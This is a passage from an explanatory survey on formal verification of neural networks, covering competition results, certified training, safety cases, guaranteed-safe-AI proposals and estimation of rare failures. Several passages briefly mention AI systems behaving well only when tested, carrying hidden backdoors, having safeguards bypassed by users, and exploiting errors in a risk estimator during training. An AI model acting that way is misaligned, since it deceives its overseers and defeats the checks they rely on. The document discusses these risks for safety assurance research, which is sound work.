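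*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), ranked seven tools on 25 benchmarks, with α,β-CROWN first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), evaluated 13 tools on 30 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. Vibecheck solved 92%, PyRAT 79% and NeuralSAT 78%. The other nine solved between 8% and 61%, partly because many entered only some of the benchmarks. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant, mostly running Claude Opus 4.8.

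The table gives the winner's results on some of the 2026 benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, weights of +1 or −1 | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
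| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verifiers have improved a lot on the ACAS Xu networks since 2017, when some of these problems took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, and α,β-CROWN needed only about two seconds for many of them. Much of this performance depends on splitting. SuperSimple, a baseline that runs a gradient attack and then computes bounds without splitting, proved only 54 of the 139 true properties.

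At this scale, verifiers could handle even networks that encode logical formulas, as in the NP-hardness proofs. One benchmark contains 100 such networks, built from random formulas with up to 100 letters, and four tools answered all of them correctly.

VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but size alone doesn't determine difficulty. Its 18 properties range from changes to a single pixel to small changes to all 150,528 pixel values, though Ladner and colleagues don't state how small. The vision transformers have about two thousand times fewer parameters, yet the winner failed to solve 77 of their 200 problems at a radius of only 1/255. Another benchmark contains networks rewritten to compute the same function with more uncertain units. The top two tools still solved all 120 of its problems, while the weakest tool that scored on it proved only 9 of the 96 true properties.

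The 94% figure doesn't estimate how often a verifier would succeed on a new network. Nearly a third of the problems came from the sentence classifiers, which are tiny. Some proposers removed images that a simple verifier could certify, which makes the remaining problems harder than average. But α,β-CROWN's developers proposed at least seven of the 24 benchmarks in the main track, and the rules let teams choose settings for each benchmark. Ladner and colleagues suggest less tuning in future competitions.

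### Wrong answers

The organisers penalised 1,135 answers in the 2026 main track for being wrong or missing a counterexample. Agate, an early prototype, accounted for 955 of them, and its developer attributes the poor result partly to a bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, Act 10, SobolBox 2, and CORA and α,β-CROWN one each. The other five tools, including Vibecheck and PyRAT, had none.

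These figures may miss many false claims that a property holds. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a tool that claims a property holds doesn't have to supply a proof. The organisers accept the claim unless another tool finds a valid counterexample.

SobolBox samples inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and reports that the property holds if it finds no violation. This doesn't prove the property, and the tool's developer openly calls such results unsound. The competition still counted 115 of them as correct on ACAS Xu because no tool found a counterexample. They probably were correct, since sound tools reached the same answers.

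Nobody knows the right answers for the vision transformers. The benchmark's proposers had removed nearly all images on which a strong attack succeeded, so a false claim of robustness was unlikely to be refuted by a counterexample. Act claimed all 200 images were robust and won the benchmark, while α,β-CROWN could prove only 123. Act's ten penalties on other benchmarks are a reason to doubt the 77 claims that α,β-CROWN could not prove.

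One way to test soundness is to plant counterexamples. For SoundnessBench, researchers construct networks and properties with known violations that gradient attacks rarely find. A verifier that relies on failed attacks, or whose bounds contain an error, may then declare a false property true. The 2026 competition included 60 such problems, 14 of which several tools agreed were true. On the other 46, the results were:

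| Tool | Counterexamples found | Penalised answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 45 | 1 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 39 | 0 | 7 |
| NeuralSAT | 13 | 8 | 25 |
| PyRAT | 7 | 0 | 39 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 0 | 46 |

SuperSimple's gradient attack found none of the planted counterexamples, but the tool made no false claims because it also requires a valid bound before it declares a property true. The winner's only penalty in the main track was for an error on this benchmark, and that error would have gone unnoticed without the planted counterexamples.

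Such tests can reveal errors but can't show that a verifier has none. A stronger remedy is to have verifiers output proofs that a simpler program can check. Ladner and colleagues say that requiring such proofs is a longer-term goal. Until then, accepting most certificates means trusting both the verifier's code and its treatment of rounding.

### Spreading the work over several processors

Most verifiers need the whole network and the matrices that describe its bounds to fit in one graphics card's memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two methods used to train large models to split this data between two cards.

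The first method divides both the weights and the bound matrices. On a network with 4,096 inputs, one hidden layer of 262,144 units and more than a billion weights, it cut peak memory from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes per card. This is the largest network in the experiments, but it was used to test memory, and the paper doesn't report proving any of its properties. The method also loosens the bounds on deeper networks, because it uses interval arithmetic for some intermediate values. In a six-layer MNIST network, the output bounds moved by about 750 to 800, which makes them useless for certification.

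The second method divides only the stored weights and reassembles each layer when the verifier needs it. It gives the same bounds as a single card and cut peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used it to prove a property of a large residual network for CIFAR-100 from the 2024 competition. But the proof needed only the first bound and no branching, and a single card could do the same with slightly less memory.

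Dividing the weights helps little once branching starts, because the adjustable slopes take up most of the memory. In one MNIST network, the weights took 1.5 megabytes and the slopes about 1.5 gigabytes as the verifier worked through nearly 50,000 branches in ten rounds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin therefore propose dividing the slopes next. That would make room for more branches at a time, but the number of branches could still grow exponentially.

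### Training networks to be certifiable

Adversarial training teaches a network to classify altered images correctly, but the trained network is usually hard to certify. Melis and colleagues trained such networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a set of 64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes. They ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of the first ten images, and it certified none of them for any network.

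Certified training includes the verifier's bounds in the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. For each training image, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound on the correct label's lead over every other label. The loss is high when these bounds are low, so training favours weights that keep the intervals narrow as well as giving the right label.

Using only interval bounds makes the network too cautious and costs a lot of accuracy. Recent methods mix two losses:

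(1 − α) × (loss on an attacked image) + α × (loss at the interval bounds).

The first loss can understate the worst case because the attack may miss it, while the second can overstate it. The weight α balances the two and can be small. Melis and colleagues tried values from 0.0005 to 0.05 on TinyImageNet. As α fell, accuracy rose both with and without attacks, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply.

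Their own method, AD-CERT, replaces the first loss with a comparison to an adversarially trained "teacher" network. The new network learns to give an attacked image the same label probabilities that the teacher gives the original image. The next table compares the two and adds the highest certified accuracy for each setting from Melis and colleagues and the 2026 competition report. All radii are in the ℓ∞ norm. AutoAttack is a standard collection of strong attacks.

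| Dataset and radius | Network | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | About 0% |
| | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| | Competition network | 83.54% | Not reported | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | About 0% |
| | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| | SortNet | 54.84% | Not reported | 40.39% |
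| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher | 46.78% | 33.16% | About 0% |
| | AD-CERT | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |
| | Wider competition network | 41.89% | Not reported | 28.35% |

AD-CERT's ordinary accuracy is 7 to 20 percentage points lower than the teacher's, with the largest loss at the largest radius. In return, the verifier can settle nearly every image. At 8/255, AutoAttack and the verifier leave fewer than 1% of the images undecided, so a better verifier could raise that network's certified accuracy by less than one percentage point. The network itself limits certified accuracy there, because it is both correct and robust on only slightly more than a third of the images.

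SortNet, which doesn't use ReLU units, does better at 8/255. Its design limits its Lipschitz constant to 1, so its output can't change by more than its input does. But at the smaller radius of 2/255, its certified accuracy is 56.94%, well below the others.

Verification time is a different obstacle, seen on the competition networks. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 images across six networks, and those attempts took more than 800 hours. At 2/255, a wider network than the one in the table had higher ordinary accuracy (85.37%) but lower certified accuracy (60.28%), because 14% of its images timed out. If it is robust on most of those images, the wider network is the better classifier, but nobody can prove that yet.

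Ranking networks by their accuracy under attack can also give the wrong order for someone who needs certificates. Melis and colleagues retrained a competing method, CC-DIST, in the same setup as their own method, AD-CERT. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, CC-DIST had higher accuracy under AutoAttack (69.97% against 68.38%) but lower certified accuracy (59.80% against 65.20%).

### The distance from language models

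Kimi K2, an open-weight language model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG16 and over 10 million times as many as the vision transformers in the competition. Those transformers have two or three layers and label only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Their designers replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with one that is easier to verify.

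For large image classifiers, verifiers prove that small changes to one picture don't change its label. They can prove broader properties of very small networks, such as that a controller for a simulated drone is stable throughout a region of possible states. The network in the drone benchmark has six inputs and 275 parameters.

The sentence classifiers come closest to handling language. One detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and the other handles medical questions. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the designers reduce to 30. The verified network takes these 30 numbers as input and has a single hidden layer of 128 units. For each sentence, the designers generate rephrasings and draw the smallest box that contains the numbers for all of them. The verifier then checks that the network gives every point in the box the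 right label.

A proof of this kind doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers, and a new rephrasing may fall outside the box. The 662 counterexamples are also hard to interpret, because a point in the box may not correspond to any sentence. For a chatbot that writes its own answers, there is no agreed perturbation set, so the first difficulty is stating the property to verify.

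## What can a safety case claim, given these limits?

The hardness theorems don't prevent a developer from proving that a particular network has a given property, especially if the developer designed the network with the proof in mind. But such a proof covers only particular inputs, small changes and a formal property, so it doesn't show that the system is safe. Harm can also come from other inputs, larger changes or events that the property leaves out.

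A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its formal use to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers have since adopted it for cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings, among other things. In a safety case, engineers divide the main claim into smaller ones and explain how the evidence supports each. The paper criticises one published outline of a safety case for AI because it gives no argument connecting the evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks.

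### One network is not every network

The theorems show that no algorithm is correct, or fast, on every network of a given kind. This doesn't rule out assuring an AI system, because a developer needs a proof for only one network and may use any method to find it.

A single yes-or-no question about a single network is never undecidable, because either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" answers it correctly. The difficulty is finding out which. For the fixed transformer described earlier, no algorithm can correctly determine for every text whether it has an adversarial suffix, but this problem is undecidable only over an infinite set of texts.

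If a particular network is too hard to verify, the developer can discard it and build one that is easier to verify, for instance by training with interval bounds. Programmers do something similar when they write loops that run a fixed number of times, so that the program is certain to stop.

A developer can also accept a verifier that sometimes returns "unknown". Sälzer and colleagues note that their undecidability theorem for transformers rules out only methods that are automatic, sound and complete all at once. The transformer verifiers they knew of were all incomplete, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly.

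Another option is to replace part of a network with ordinary code. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a small network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool turned it into a Python program, and the researchers proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of a popular software-testing library welcomes such replacements where they work but doubts that software that people can check by hand can match machine learning at what machine learning does best.

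The drawback of choosing a verifiable design is that certified networks are less accurate. A buyer or regulator can't choose the design, but may be able to reject networks that come without a proof of robustness.

If a network fails certification, its developer will want to change a few weights without invalidating the rest of the safety case. Wurm shows that deciding whether such a repair exists is in Σ2P if the new weights must come from a finite grid. If they can be any real numbers, his best upper bound is a class that is probably larger. A repair tool that searches over real numbers and then rounds the result therefore solves a different problem from the one its user has.

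### From certificates to safety in use

Certificates on test inputs do not prove that a system is safe. They apply only to the tested inputs, they cover small perturbations but not everything attackers do, and they establish a formal property that may not rule out the harm the system must avoid.

A certificate covers the perturbation set of one input. If a verifier certifies 65% of 10,000 test images, it would probably certify between 64% and 66% of further images from the same source. The 65% figure is an estimate from a sample, however rigorous each certificate is, and it may be wrong if the source changes. A system can instead check every input as it arrives, as Counter-Attack does, but the label it checks can be robust and still incorrect.

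Test records without certificates have the same weakness. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) consider an automated car that drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This is slightly too strong, since the 3/n rule for random tests gives a 95% confidence bound of about three failures per million miles. They also note that any such bound assumes unchanged conditions, and human drivers might become more aggressive around automated cars once they get used to them.

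Attackers also don't have to stay within the perturbation set. Brightening every pixel value by 9/255 takes an image outside the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, though few people would notice the change. A sticker changes fewer pixels but alters them much more, and someone attacking a chatbot can rewrite the whole request. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got around its safeguards within a day. Attackers have also broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

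Finally, a correct and robust label may not prevent harm. A car can recognise a stop sign and still brake too late. Safety is sometimes easier to define for the whole system than for its parts. Nobody has a mathematical definition of what a pedestrian looks like, but a rule can require the car to keep a minimum distance from people.

Safety claims are harder to make about chatbots, because whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person and the world. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring instead that a chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but verifying this would require a reliable way to read beliefs from a network. A measurable substitute for harm may work well until a system optimises for it, after which it may no longer match actual harm.

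### The case for guaranteed safety

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to address these gaps with explicit mathematics. They call an AI system guaranteed safe if it has a quantitative guarantee built from three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a comparable quantitative guarantee, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

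For an automated car, the specification could be a ranked set of driving rules. The world model would cover roads, weather and other road users. While the car drives, monitors would check whether the model's assumptions still hold. If an assumption failed, a backup system with a smaller set of guaranteed rules would take over.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read. Ordinary tests are near the bottom. At level 7, the search concentrates on likely failures and would eventually cover every input if it ran forever. Level 8 adds a formula for how much the search has covered so far, and level 9 requires a sound bound on the probability of failure. Dalrymple and colleagues consider only levels 8 to 10 strong. On this scale, a gradient attack with endless random restarts reaches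 level 7 at most. The exact verifiers in the annual competition reach level 9, but only for narrow properties such as an unchanged label.

They mainly argue that tests can't rule out certain failures. A system might recognise that it is being tested and behave well only then, or contain a backdoor that no efficient test detects. They also draw a comparison with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence for quantitative engineering but weaker evidence for formal proof, because engineers achieved the improvement with approximate models and safety margins.

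Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also contributed to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed in 2023 to build such guarantees from the hardware up. Sensors, memory and processors would come with proofs that they meet their specifications and reveal tampering. Larger systems would combine these parts and their proofs. Early uses could include chips that work only in a certain place or for a limited time, and DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens.

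### Objections and replies

*Formal Verification is Overrated* objects that even a small language model with a few billion parameters is far too large to verify. Today's verifiers still can't handle a model that size. The talk also mentions that proofs assume exact real-number arithmetic, while programs round.

The speaker also objects that a world model moves the problem without solving it, because somebody must still show that the model matches the world. The speaker would rather spend the time examining possible threats directly. Supporters can reply that writing down a world model makes its assumptions explicit, so others can check them. They also want the model to be cautious, allowing for more outcomes than can really happen. But the proof no longer applies if something happens that the model excludes, and a model that allows for almost everything may make it impossible to prove that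 any useful system is safe.

The dispute over DNA synthesisers depends on which property the proof must cover. The talk's objection is that proving each sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in biology, which assumes that the proposal requires such a proof. Proving that a machine refuses every sequence on a fixed list is much easier, because it only requires comparing symbols. That proof would not cover unlisted pathogens, and somebody would still have to confirm that the machine in the laboratory matches the design in the proof.

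Better AI might change what is feasible. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training AI systems to write formal proofs that a checker of a few hundred lines could verify, so no one would have to trust the system that wrote them. This addresses the verifier more directly than the other two parts. AI could also suggest specifications and find flaws in them, but no simple program can check whether a specification captures what people mean by harm.

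### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

Where a proof is out of reach, a developer might settle for a good estimate of how often a system fails. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, studies failures that are too rare to appear in tests. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* defines the problem for a model M, a distribution of inputs and a program C that returns 1 if an output is catastrophic. The task is to estimate

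Pr[C(M(x)) = 1]

when this probability is too small for random sampling.

An estimate can use a network's structure instead. Suppose a network's score has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, is the sum of many small independent parts, and causes a catastrophe when it exceeds 5. If the score follows a bell curve, the probability of a catastrophe is about 3 in 10 million, and we can calculate this without running the network. But a backdoor that raises the score to 6 on one input in 100,000 would barely change the mean or standard deviation, and the true probability would be over 30 times the estimate.

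*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) therefore considers estimators that also take arguments about a network's structure as input. Without any arguments, the estimator treats the network as if its weights were random. An argument doesn't have to be a proof, but it should improve the estimate if it explains what training has built into the weights, such as the backdoor in this example.

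*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested two kinds of estimator on small transformers. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the rare output, then corrects for how much more often the search finds them than random sampling would. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the network's output scores and extends it to rare values. Both did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. But it can underestimate the probability if the search misses a whole class of failures.

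*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies fully connected networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Its method starts with the mean and covariance of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them. It can also track higher-order cumulants, which measure how far the values depart from a normal distribution. For networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, the paper proves that the method can match the average error of sampling with about n times less computation, where n is the network's width, provided the required error is small enough.

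In experiments on ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues also estimated the probability that a value in a four-layer network exceeds a threshold. Their method used about as much computation as 5,695 samples and had a relative error below 30% for probabilities around two in a million. It beat all the alternatives for probabilities down to about two in 100 million.

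These results are far from sufficient for a safety case for a deployed model. The error is an average over random networks, so the estimate isn't an upper bound for any particular network. Wu and colleagues leave trained networks and networks chosen by an adversary as open problems. Using their estimates to train a small network to imitate another was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

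One of ARC's researchers describes a plan to record structure as training adds it to a network, because it might be hidden in the finished network. He says the researchers don't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of turning structure into better estimates. The plan also involves training a model until its estimated risk is low, which could reward the model for exploiting errors in the estimator, so the estimator would need to be robust to this pressure. Developers could test the estimator's calibration on failures common enough to be counted, but good calibration on those wouldn't guarantee accuracy on the rarest failures.

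### What regulators ask for and developers provide

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. It lists adversarial examples among the attacks that technical measures must address where appropriate, but it doesn't require a proof or set a numerical limit. The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, describes how to use formal methods to assess a neural network's robustness. In the United States, the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the standards agency NIST includes security and resilience among the characteristics of trustworthy AI.

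According to Feakins and colleagues, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks. The UK AI Security Institute has published outlines of possible arguments, including one that a model isn't capable of dangerous cyberattacks. Feakins and colleagues object that such arguments mostly come after training and treat a model as safe because its developer found no problems at deployment. This is the same reasoning as inferring robustness from a failed attack, and it doesn't prove that the model is safe.

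Aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, not only because test flights don't crash. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that merely approves a finished product. The theory of robustness also supports considering safety throughout development, because the choice of architecture and training method largely determines whether anyone can certify a network later.

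### Matching a claim to its evidence

Suppose a factory has a robot arm that must stop when a person's hand enters its area. A camera takes one picture each time something enters, and the arm keeps moving only if a classifier labels the picture "clear". The developer tests the classifier on 10,000 independent pictures of hands taken in the factory. It wrongly labels 10 of them "clear". Of the other 9,990, a verifier certifies 9,700 for changes of up to 2/255 per pixel value, an attack succeeds on 120, and 170 are undecided.

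The table gives narrower claims than "The arm is safe because we have verified its classifier", which would go far beyond this evidence. These claims assume that the factory also has a light curtain (a row of light beams that stops the arm when interrupted) and that the curtain misses at most one hand in 1,000.

| Claim | Evidence | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| For 9,700 of the 10,000 test pictures, no change of up to 2/255 per pixel value produces the label "clear". | Certificates | The verifier has no relevant errors and accounts for the program's rounding. |
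| The same is true of at least 96.6% of future pictures of hands. | A statistical bound with 95% confidence | Future pictures come from the same conditions as the test pictures. |
| Even with such changes, the camera system and the light curtain both miss at most about 3.4 hands in 100,000. | The previous claim and the light curtain's failure rate | The two systems fail independently, and the arm stops in time when either detects a hand. |

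The last claim addresses the harm most directly, but it relies on the most assumptions. Dust could blind the camera and the light curtain at the same time, and multiplying their failure rates would then greatly underestimate the chance that both fail. The claim also doesn't cover a glove that makes a hand look like part of the machine, because the glove changes the image by much more than 2/255. The developer would need to test gloves separately or forbid them near the arm.
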